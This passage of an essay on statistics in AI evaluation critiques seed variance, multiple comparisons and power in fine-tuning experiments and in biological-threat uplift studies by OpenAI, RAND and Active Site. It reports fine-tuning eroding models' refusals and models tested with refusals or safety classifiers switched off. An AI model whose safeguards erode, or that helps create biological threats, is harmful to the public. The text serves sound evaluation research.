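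The researchers kept one null result that their own measurement of the variation between runs undermines. Under the heading "Data selection does nothing", they compare two models, each trained on 15,607 examples. The model whose examples were chosen for well-structured reasoning scored 69.5, and the one whose examples were chosen at random scored 69.0. They had predicted in advance that selection would win by more than 2 points, and they judged the half-point difference against the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. But they report only one score for each arm. If the standard deviation between runs is 4.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 6.2, and the 95% interval for the effect of selection runs from about −12 to +13 points. Without the earlier, larger study they cite, which also found no benefit, there would be little reason to think selection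 useless.

### Harmfulness scores that depend on the seed

Safety scores can vary between runs about as much as accuracy does. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied the known problem that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned two small open models on two general-purpose datasets, with five seeds for each combination. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils.

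In the most extreme of many cases, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was trained on the Dolly dataset for four epochs, and its harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. The highest and lowest of five draws from a normal distribution are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. The typical standard deviation was smaller.

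Some of the gap comes from randomness in the answers, because Fraser and colleagues ran this test at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests and scores near 0.78, this randomness can add a standard deviation of at most 2 points, which would be about a quarter of the variance here. The rest probably came from training, since scores also varied between seeds at temperature zero.

Suppose a team tests a new way to preserve safety during fine-tuning by training one model with it and one without. Even if the method does nothing, the team could see harmfulness fall from 0.82 to 0.73 by chance and report a success. An unlucky pair of seeds could also completely hide a real 9-point reduction.

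### The error from runs and the error from questions

A comparison of two training methods has a standard error with two parts. Suppose researchers train *R* models with each method and give all of them the same *n* questions. Then

SE = √(2*τ*²/*R* + *v*/*n*)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation between runs of the same method, assumed equal for both methods, and *v* is the variance of the paired difference on a single question, the quantity in the second bracket of Miller's sample-size formula. More runs shrink the first term and more questions shrink the second.

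With *τ* at 4.4 points and three runs per arm, the first term alone gives a standard error of √(2 × 4.4²/3), or about 3.6 points. Adding more questions cannot bring the standard error below that. The table adds the second term, using Miller's value of 1/9 for *v*.

| Runs per arm | Standard error with 100 questions | With 1,000 questions | With 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 6.3 points | 6.2 points |
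| 3 | 4.9 points | 3.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |

A team with three runs per arm and 1,000 questions would barely reduce its standard error by writing another 9,000 questions. Adding seven runs per arm would cut it by 40%.

Leaving out the first term also produces false positives. With one run per arm and 1,000 questions, an analysis that considers only the questions gives a standard error of about 1 point, so any difference above 2.1 points counts as significant. Among the three identical runs in the Greek study, two of the three pairs differ by at least 7.5 points, so this analysis would have shown a highly significant difference between runs of the same method.

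A model's answers form a group, as ten rewordings of one request do, because they are all affected by the same random variation in the training run that produced the model. The simplest correct analysis is to average the scores within each run and compare the two sets of averages.

The first term disappears when both arms use the same trained model, as when researchers run a filter over one finished model's answers. Fraser and colleagues could have used this in another comparison, where they tested each of their fine-tuned models at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The Llama models were on average more harmful at 0.7. They warn that someone with only one model might have concluded otherwise, because the ranges of scores at the two temperatures overlapped. But those ranges mostly reflect differences between the models. The change within each model between temperatures would be a more precise measure.

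### How many runs a comparison needs

Before the repeated runs, the largest difference Kirouane and Petrocheilos had seen between two single runs was 6.3 points. They calculate that detecting an effect of that size with 90% power would take about 11 runs per arm, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They did not have the resources for either experiment. At the more usual 80% power, the same formula gives about 8 and 30 runs.

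The calculation assumes that the spread is exactly 4.4 points, but the confidence interval for the spread runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three runs per arm would be enough to detect the 6.3-point effect if the true spread were 2.3 points, but about 400 per arm would be needed if it were 27.7.

The formula also uses 1.96 standard errors as the threshold for significance, which is too low for a handful of runs. When researchers have to estimate the spread from the same few runs, the estimate will sometimes be far too small by chance, making a random difference look significant. A t-test allows for this by raising the threshold. The next table gives the minimum detectable effect for a two-sided t-test at the 5% level with 80% power.

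| Runs per arm | Standard errors needed for significance | Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations between runs | The same effect if the spread is 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 13.5 points |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 9 points |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 6 points |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 4 points |

Few changes to a training method alter a score by 13 points. If the true effect is 6.3 points and the spread is 4.4, three runs per arm have about 27% power. A null result then has an evidence ratio of 0.77, so someone who began at even odds that the effect exists should still put its probability at about 43%. Such a result would be weak evidence that a cheaper method does no worse.

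With three runs per arm, a permutation test can't reach significance. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, 2 of the 20 divisions are that extreme, so the p-value is 0.1. A significant result from three runs per arm therefore depends on the t-test's assumption that scores are normally distributed, which occasional failed runs would violate. With four runs per arm, the permutation test's lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

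Researchers who compare several methods can estimate the spread from all of them together. Five methods with three runs each provide ten degrees of freedom, compared with two for a single method. An estimated spread of 4.4 points would then have an interval of about 3.1 to 7.7, instead of 2.3 to 27.7. But this only works if the methods' results vary by about the same amount between runs, which isn't always true.

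Researchers usually do few runs because of cost, which is a good reason for large models but a weaker one for small models. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which cost $17.42 per run on one dataset and $37.95 on the other. At the lower price, ten runs in each of two arms would cost about $350. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether one run on each of five models is really worth more than five runs on one model.

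Whether to add models or repeat runs depends on the claim. If researchers want to know a method's average effect across many models, testing it on a new model is usually more informative than repeating it on an old one. Each new model's run also includes new random variation from training. But with one run per model, researchers can't tell whether a surprising result for a particular model comes from the model or the seed.

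### Resampling answers from one trained model

Some teams that can't afford repeated training repeat a cheaper step. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making models more helpful on sensitive requests without making them less safe. The model rewrites a request to bring out a harmless need behind it, then uses the rewritten request to improve its first answer. It then trains on the improved answers. A judge model compares the model's answers before and after training.

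An appendix on variation between seeds reports results for two of the seven models. Manoranjan and colleagues kept one trained version of each and generated answers to 50 prompts five times. Llama 3.1 8B's new answers won 89.4% of the comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Phi-4's won 70.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. These seeds controlled only the sampling of answers, so the standard deviations don't include variation from training. They acknowledge this and add that the exercise does not substitute for retraining.

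Their significance tests have the same limit. One is a t-test on three equal splits of the test data. The splits are sets of prompts given to a single trained model, though they can look like three repetitions of the experiment. The other tests treat individual prompts as the observations.

The small number of runs hardly matters for the claim that the method makes Llama 3.1 8B more helpful. The trained model won 90% of its comparisons and lost 9%, and a useless method would be very unlikely to produce that result through luck in training. The number of runs matters more for the claim that a model learns as well from its own rewritten answers as from those of a larger "teacher" model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate was 89.7% in a single run with the model's own answers and 83.4% in a single run with the teacher's, a difference of 6.3 points.

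The seven models together provide a better test, because each comparison involves newly trained models. Four models had a higher win rate after learning from their own answers, and three after learning from the teacher. Self-teaching was better by 2.5 points on average, and a t-test that treats each model as one observation gives a 95% interval from about −12 to +17. Manoranjan and colleagues call the two approaches competitive, which is reasonable if it means that neither has been shown to be better, but the data are also consistent with a large average difference in either direction.

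They say that retraining every model from several seeds would have exceeded their budget, but retraining one small model might have fit within it. Their 70-billion-parameter model took about 19 GPU-hours to train (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), and they say smaller models need proportionally less. At that rate, five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 11 GPU-hours.

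### Repeating the untrained baseline

Another check that takes little compute is to test the original model more than once. Any apparent improvement or decline between tests must come from the testing, because the model hasn't changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied this check to self-training, in which a model learns from answers it generated itself. They counted the problems that Qwen3-8B could solve only before training and those it could solve only after.

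The researchers tested the untrained model twice on 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer per problem at temperature zero. In the second test, the model appeared to have lost the ability to solve nine problems and gained the ability to solve six, which a reader could mistake for damage from training. When the researchers instead took 128 answers to each problem and estimated how often the model solved it, they found one apparent loss and no gains.

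The first of these results bears on the Greek study, which attributed the entire gap between its seeds to training because temperature zero was supposed to make the answers repeatable. In Xu and colleagues' test, 7.5% of the verdicts still changed at temperature zero, mostly because the server processed many requests at once. On 1,000 questions, this much variation would give the difference between two tests a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is too small to explain the Greek study's 7.7-point gap.

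Researchers who compare several methods can repeat the baseline with almost no extra work, because they normally test the untrained model at the start of each arm. Xu and colleagues had 11 such tests on one benchmark. They found that four tests were still too few to estimate the noise reliably, while nine gave a stable estimate.

But retesting an untrained model measures only the noise in testing, and a result can be far above that noise and still depend on the training seed. One of the methods, majority-vote self-training, has the model answer each problem eight times and trains it on the answers that agree with the most common one. On a set of 1,163 problems, the trained model failed 88 that it could solve before. An untrained model tested the same number of times typically lost 8, so the damage to that trained model was more than testing noise.

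Xu and colleagues then repeated the training with two more seeds and compared all three models on 175 of the problems. The models lost 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 problems for each one they gained, and their accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The method would have seemed to do more good than harm from the first run alone, and more harm than good from either of the others. A second method, which trained only on solutions that reached the right answer, gained 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed. Results clearly varied more between runs for the first method than for the second, so a single estimate of spread from both would be misleading.

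More training runs do not make up for too few questions. Xu and colleagues checked whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On 10 prompts, refusals fell by 10 points, but the drop disappeared when they used 50 prompts.

### When three runs are enough

Three runs per arm can detect an effect of about three standard deviations, and some effects are much larger. Xu and colleagues compared majority-vote self-training with training on a stronger model's solutions, using problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Across three seeds each, accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points with self-training and by +13.0, +14.7 and +15.8 points with the stronger model's solutions. The average difference is 13.7 points, about seven times the standard deviation between runs of the same method. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.001 and a 95% confidence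 interval of roughly 9 to 18 points. More runs would narrow the interval but would be very unlikely to change which method scores higher.

The Greek study also has effects of this kind. The three runs that differed so much in accuracy produced reasoning with median lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words, compared with 1,010 for the original model. The standard deviation across the three runs is about 11 words. The upper end of its confidence interval is about 67 words, and the reduction in length is about 13 times that. The language of the reasoning changed just as clearly. The original model never reasoned mainly in Greek on 5,156 Greek questions, while the fine-tuned models did so at least 97% of the time.

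Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that such behaviour is a more reliable measure of fine-tuning than accuracy. That holds for the two measures they chose, but not for every behaviour. Omitting the requested final line is also a behaviour, and the share of answers that omitted it ranged from 3% to 41% across the same three seeds. Researchers therefore have to measure the spread separately for each outcome.

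In the Canadian experiments, fine-tuning made the open models substantially more harmful for every combination of model and dataset. The seed affected how harmful they became, but not the conclusion that fine-tuning had weakened their safety. Showing that one dataset does more damage than another, or that a countermeasure removes part of the damage, takes more runs because those differences are smaller.

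Three runs can also reveal a frequent failure. When Xu and colleagues used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning on difficult problems, all three runs ended with the model repeating itself until it hit the length limit. The runs used different seeds and collapsed after one, two and three rounds of training. Three failures in three runs show with 95% confidence that this set-up fails at least 37% of the time. Three successes would have been much weaker evidence that it was safe, because they would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

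## OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threat information

Some safety questions need experiments on people, because the danger is what a person could do with a model's help. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much access to a model improves people's performance. People vary a lot, as training runs do, and each extra participant is expensive.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early uplift experiment that tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information about creating biological threats. OpenAI reported no statistically significant difference, and critics soon disputed the study's statistics.

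The participants were 50 experts with doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet plus GPT-4, which made four arms of 25 people. The experts used a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions without refusing, and the students used the standard version.

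Everyone attempted the same five research tasks. Graders who didn't know which arm an answer came from scored its accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10. The other two measures were the time taken and the participant's own difficulty rating.

Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. Among students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found no significant effect on any of the five measures and concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

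### Fifty tests and one significance level

OpenAI ran many tests, so it used a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%. If a model has no effect on anything, the chance of at least one false positive in *c* independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95ᶜ, which is 40% for ten tests and 92% for fifty.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each result must be significant at the 0.5% level instead of the 5% level, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* warns that the correction also leads to more missed effects.

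OpenAI doesn't state how many tests it corrected for. It describes one-sided t-tests on every measure, for each task and each group, which makes 5 × 5 × 2 = 50. In that case each test had to reach a p-value of 0.001. The table shows what this does to power with 25 people per arm. (It uses the normal approximation, which is slightly generous at this size.)

| True effect, in standard deviations | Power of one test at 5% | Power of one test at 0.1% |
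|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 27% |
| 1.1 | 99% | 79% |

The correction raises the minimum detectable effect from about 0.7 standard deviations to about 1.1. Without it, a null result has an evidence ratio of 0.21 for a true effect of 0.7, so someone who began at even odds would put the probability of such an effect at 17%. With the correction, the ratio is 0.73 and the probability is 42%.

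Correcting only for the ten accuracy tests would have given a minimum detectable effect of just under 1 standard deviation.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when tests are related, as these were, because the same people produced all the scores. It can also discard many results when there are many tests. *Large scale meta-analysis of preclinical toxicity data for target characterisation* found 364 significant associations before Bonferroni correction and only 38 after. In a search for hazards, some of the discarded associations may be real.

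A milder alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the p-values and uses a threshold that depends on rank. With 50 tests, a single low p-value must still reach 0.001, but if ten are at or below 0.01, all ten count as significant. The procedure therefore helps most when many modest effects appear together.

Medical researchers usually avoid the problem by naming a single primary outcome before the trial, so that its test can use the full 5% significance threshold instead of sharing it with other tests. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, a 2025 guide for dental researchers, recommends naming exactly one primary outcome.

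### The footnote on total accuracy

In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that if it had assessed only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". OpenAI doesn't specify whether it means the difference for the experts, the students or both. It most likely means the experts, because their gain was more than three times as large as the students'.

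Besides avoiding the correction, testing the total removes some of the noise by averaging over five tasks. Suppose scores on a single task have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. If GPT-4 truly adds 0.88 points to every task, a test on one task at the 0.1% level has about 3% power, while one test on the average score at the 5% level has nearly 60%.

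The footnote also allows a rough estimate of the confidence interval, which OpenAI's summary does not report. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points was significant in a one-sided 5% test, its standard error was at most about 0.52 points. The 95% interval would then be, at its widest, about −0.2 to +1.9 points.

"At most a mild uplift" is a claim about the upper end of that interval, a true gain of nearly 2 points out of 10. Such a gain may or may not be mild, and OpenAI says nobody yet knows how large an increase would be dangerous. For the students, a similar standard error would give an interval from about −0.8 to +1.3.

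### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction. He wrote that it is for "fishing expeditions", in which researchers run many tests with no clear hypothesis and report whichever gives a significant result. This study had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a language model makes people more accurate, and the obvious test of it was significant.

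Marcus is right that 50 separate tests were a poor way to answer that question. But OpenAI does not report having named total accuracy as its primary outcome in advance. With five measures and two groups, OpenAI could have singled out any of ten totals afterwards. Accuracy in the expert group is a natural choice, but it also showed the largest gain in score. Correcting for all ten totals would put the threshold at 0.005, and the footnote doesn't give the p-value needed to tell whether the result passed. The uncorrected result is suggestive evidence of uplift, and certainly not evidence of its absence. Marcus proposes a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which would resolve the dispute.

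Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that "the results" would have been significant without the correction. OpenAI's footnote supports this only for total accuracy.

Marcus also argues from the number of people who scored at least 8 out of 10, the level that OpenAI treated as a cause for concern. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compares this with five coin flips that all come up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%.

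The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the five results are not independent, as coin flips would be. If the GPT-4 arm happened to include a few stronger experts, it would tend to do better on every task. If the differences on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3, the GPT-4 arm would come out ahead on all five about 10% of the time even if the model were no help. With a correlation of 0.5, this would happen one time in six. Marcus also chose to focus on the experts after seeing both groups' results, which gave him a second chance to find such a pattern by luck.

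A colleague of his noted that nine of the ten comparisons across both groups went in the predicted direction. This is a better argument because the students were different people from those in the other group. If the comparisons were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least nine would go in the predicted direction about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks within each group, the figure is about 5%.

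On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus says that, on one interpretation, GPT-4 made experts four times as likely to succeed. The difference is 12 percentage points, and a 95% interval based on the Wilson intervals for the two rates runs from about −6 to +31 points. If the five successes were distributed at random among the 50 experts, at least four would be in the GPT-4 arm about 17% of the time. If one of the four successes with GPT-4 had occurred in the other arm, the ratio would have been 3 to 2.

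So the result neither supports nor rules out a fourfold increase. Detecting a true rise from 4% to 16% with 80% power takes about 75 people per arm, even in a one-sided test at 5%. Marcus himself points out that using a threshold discards information, since a rise from 2 to 7 counts as no change. The average score is a better measure of whether GPT-4 helped, although it might not reveal a danger that comes from a few highly successful people.

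### What a false alarm costs, and what a miss costs

OpenAI had already conceded much of this. It wrote that its sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected" and noted that standard methods are designed to limit false positives. The study was meant as a tripwire, a test that warns developers when a model may have become dangerous. A false alarm in such a test leads to more testing and perhaps a delayed release, while a missed effect could mean releasing a model that helps somebody cause mass casualties.

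These costs can guide the choice of alpha. If *C*_F is the cost of a false alarm and *C*_M the cost of a miss, the expected cost of a test is

P(no effect) × alpha × *C*_F + P(effect) × (1 − power) × *C*_M

Raising alpha makes false alarms more common and misses rarer. The best alpha is the one where a further increase would add as much harm from false alarms as it prevents from misses. The next table is for a study with 25 people per arm, even prior odds that an effect exists, and an effect size of 0.7 standard deviations if it does. The last column gives the relative harm of the two errors at which each alpha would be best.

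| One-sided alpha | Power | Cost of a false alarm divided by cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27% | about 100 |
| 5% | 80% | about 3 |
| 11% | 89% | 1 |
| 38% | 98% | 0.1 |

A team that uses the corrected threshold treats a false alarm as about 100 times as bad as a miss, but a warning system should treat a miss as worse. Even a team that gave the effect only a 10% chance beforehand would have to consider a false alarm about 11 times as bad to justify that threshold. The usual 5% threshold also favours avoiding false alarms, though much less.

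Running all 50 tests at an alpha of 5% or more would raise an alarm after almost every experiment, and people would soon ignore the alarms. A better design has one primary test, chosen in advance, with a fairly high alpha and enough people to make a miss unlikely. Such a test needs about 70 people per arm to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 95% power and a one-sided alpha of 10%. If the result is significant, a second experiment can check it.

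OpenAI kept the number of participants down partly because every repetition exposes more people to information about biological threats. A developer that can't recruit 70 people per arm can still raise alpha to increase power without exposing more people. It first has to decide how large an effect would matter, and OpenAI had no agreed figure to use.

### The RAND study

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a similar experiment the same month. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 15 teams of three researchers play attackers and write a plan over seven weeks. The main comparison used 12 teams. Eight had the internet and one of two language models, and four had only the internet. Experts in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

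The teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. The team is the unit of analysis, so the comparison is between 8 teams and 4 teams, not 24 people and 12 people. The standard error calculated from the published scores is about 0.46 points, and the 95% interval is about −1.2 to +0.8. The standard deviation between teams was about 0.9 points, so the data are compatible with a benefit of almost one standard deviation. If the footnote in OpenAI's study refers to the experts, their gain was at least about half a standard deviation. The two studies measured different things, but their results don't conflict.

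Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1 point. That is roughly the smallest *observed* difference that would have been significant, so the power to detect a true change of 1 point was only about 50%. The minimum detectable effect was about 1.4 points. They also say that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would require a sample ten times as large. Based on their published scores, a sample of that size would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. Reaching 80% power would require more than 30 times as many teams as the study had, or about 400.

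Much of the noise came from differences between people. Three further teams with unusual backgrounds all had a model, yet their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24, the lowest and highest of all 15 teams. The top score did not go through the full review, which had lowered the others by about half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model. Matching the teams more closely on skill would therefore raise power without adding people.

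The report's conclusions vary in strength. Near the end, Mouton and colleagues write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", which is accurate. But their key findings include the claim that planning such an attack is beyond the models' "capability frontier". RAND's abstract states that the models "did not measurably change the risk", which could be true even if the study measured risk poorly. Walsh quotes a stronger version, that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", and an online summary was titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. The results can't support either of these last two claims, because the interval reaches +0.8 points.

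Mouton and colleagues also read the teams' conversations with the models and found no output that gave a meaningful advantage over the internet. One of the models refused so many questions that its users went back to search engines. The conversations are better evidence than the p-value that those models gave little help, but they apply to models with their safeguards on. OpenAI's experts used a version of GPT-4 without refusals, which may be one reason they gained more.

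Both studies tested models from 2023, and neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan in a laboratory, which a trial in 2025 examined more directly. According to *OpenAI says o1-preview can't meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI reported later in 2024 that its newer model o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. OpenAI raised its risk rating from low to medium. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper published by RAND itself, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security.

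## The 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices

OpenAI's 2024 study scored written answers and did not report a primary outcome chosen in advance. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in synthetic biology, improved on both points in a summer 2025 trial by having novices work in a real laboratory and registering its main test before they started. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

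The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff judged whether each sample met the criteria for success without knowing which arm it came from.

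The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was success at all three.

### What the result excludes

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference between the rates is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9.

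The trial excludes a gain of more than about 7 percentage points, but it does not exclude a doubling of the completion rate, which would add only 6.6 points to the 6.6% baseline. It also doesn't exclude a large drop in the completion rate caused by the models.

With a model's help, probably no more than 7 extra people would become capable in every 100 novices like those in the trial. Whether models multiply a small existing risk depends instead on the ratio of the success rates with and without a model, which the trial leaves very uncertain.

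Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, warns that with so few completions, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people with models had succeeded, the estimate would have favoured the models. A significant result would have required 13 successes in the group with models, against five in the group without.

### How 90% power was lost

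Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, 75 people per arm give 90% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The next table compares these assumptions with the results.

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
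| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The assumption for growing cells without models was almost exactly right. The other two assumptions were more than three times the observed values, and completing the sequence required success at both of those tasks. Hong and colleagues expected about 44 completions in total but got nine. Power depends mostly on the number of completions, just as it depends mostly on the number of harmful outputs when those are rare.

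Hong and colleagues recalculated the power from the observed baseline, using odds ratios. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with models divided by the odds without them. They calculated a power of 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. The original plan implied an odds ratio of about 2.9. At the observed baseline, the trial would miss an effect of that size about a quarter of the time. This calculation avoids the fallacy of observed power because it takes only the baseline, not the effect sizes, from the data.

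| True odds ratio | Completion rate with models, from a 6.6% baseline | Power | Evidence ratio of "not significant" | Evidence ratio of the actual split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 36% | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 17% | 73% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The fourth column uses only the fact that the result was not significant. Someone who initially thought the true odds ratio was equally likely to be 1 or 2 should still give 2 a probability of 40%. If the alternative to 1 is 3 instead of 2, that probability is 22%.

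The last column also uses the direction of the result. Nine people succeeded, and four of them had models. If models make no difference, the probability that exactly four of the nine had them is 25%. If the odds ratio is 2, the probability is 10.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.42. The reader who began at even odds between no effect and an odds ratio of 2 ends at 30% for the odds ratio of 2. The same calculation for an odds ratio of 3 gives 14%. The full result is better evidence against a large effect than the verdict alone, because the arm with models did slightly worse.

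Even the power estimates of 36% and 73% may be too high. Hong and colleagues do not state which test they assumed for those estimates, but they analyzed the trial with Fisher's exact test, which they chose before seeing the results by arm because there were so few completions. A direct calculation for that test gives a power of about 24% for an odds ratio of 2 and 59% for an odds ratio of 3.

For 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 in a one-sided 5% test, each arm needs

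*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0658 × 0.9342 + 0.1235 × 0.8765) / (0.1235 − 0.0658)²

That comes to a little over 310 people per arm, about four times as many as the trial had. Everyone started in a single batch, so Active Site could not add more people once the low completion rates became clear. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies to estimate the baseline, or longer trials in which more people finish.

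### Success at single tasks

More people succeeded at single tasks than at the whole sequence, so the trial could detect smaller effects on single tasks. For an odds ratio of 2, it had about 66% power on the cell-growing task, where the baseline success rate was 55%. Power improved much less on the other two core tasks, which few people completed.

The arm with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was 13.6 points, in growing cells (95% interval −1.8 to +28.1, one-sided p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was 17 points (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02).

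Hong and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that access to models "did improve cell culture performance". Success at single tasks was a secondary outcome, and they tested four such outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons because they considered each task a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have set the threshold at 0.0125, and both p-values are above that. Leaving out people with poor attendance also weakens the comparison, because attendance came after random assignment and the models could have affected it. The faster times come largely from the same successes, so they do not independently confirm the result.

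The results of single tasks are also hard to interpret separately, because participants chose what to work on and could attempt to produce a virus only after growing cells successfully. A model that helps with growing cells therefore gives people more chances at the virus task, even if its advice on that task is useless.

### Counting partial progress

With a yes-or-no outcome, someone who failed at the last step counts the same as someone who never started. So Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got in four of the tasks, excluding the introductory one.

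This can greatly increase power. For an ordered outcome with several levels, a standard approximation for the number of people per arm is

*n* = 6 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σ*p*ₖ³)]

where OR is the odds ratio to detect and *p*ₖ is the share of all participants who end at level *k*. With only two levels, and about 9% of people succeeding, an odds ratio of 2 requires about 300 people per arm. With five equally common levels it requires about 80, roughly the size of Active Site's trial.

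For 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with models. A Bayesian analysis put the probability that models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four, so a few more early starters in one arm can put it ahead at every later step. Marcus's five tasks had a similar problem.

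The early steps are also weak signs of ability. One is the participant's own report of having started, and another is requesting materials, even the wrong ones. On the DNA task, people with models made their first request sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as people without them. They fell behind only at the last step, completing the task. The formula assumes that a model multiplies the odds by the same factor at every level, which is doubtful if models mainly help people get started.

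Active Site also preregistered an intermediate milestone for each task. The arm with models was ahead on three of the four milestones and level on the fourth, but none of the differences was significant.

### Pooling the five tasks

After seeing how few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model estimates a separate effect of AI help for each task but assumes the five effects are related, so it pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. It also estimates each participant's skill, so one skilled person's five successes do not count as five independent pieces of evidence.

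The model estimates that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On a ratio scale, the core-sequence interval is about half as wide as the primary analysis's interval. Getting the same precision by recruiting more people would have required nearly four times as many participants.

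The extra precision depends on assuming that the effects on different tasks are related. The observed risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, and the estimate rose to 1.32 because the statistical model combined it with results from tasks on which AI help seemed more useful. The DNA task held most people back, and AI models often gave wrong advice on it, so the effect of AI help on that task may really be smaller. Five tasks are also too few for a reliable estimate of how much the effect varies between tasks.

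The pooled analysis puts the probability of any benefit on a typical task at 85.5%. With a weak prior, this is about as strong as the evidence from a one-sided p-value of 0.15. It makes a modest benefit more likely than not, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the fact, and it could not have confirmed a benefit even if they had planned it. In its favour, three alternative models gave similar pooled estimates, and the analysis code is public.

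Pooling mostly raised the lower limit and the central estimate, and did little to rule out a large danger. The upper limit for a typical task is 2.62, the same to two decimal places as in the primary analysis, but this is a coincidence because the two numbers measure different things.

### What forecasters expected

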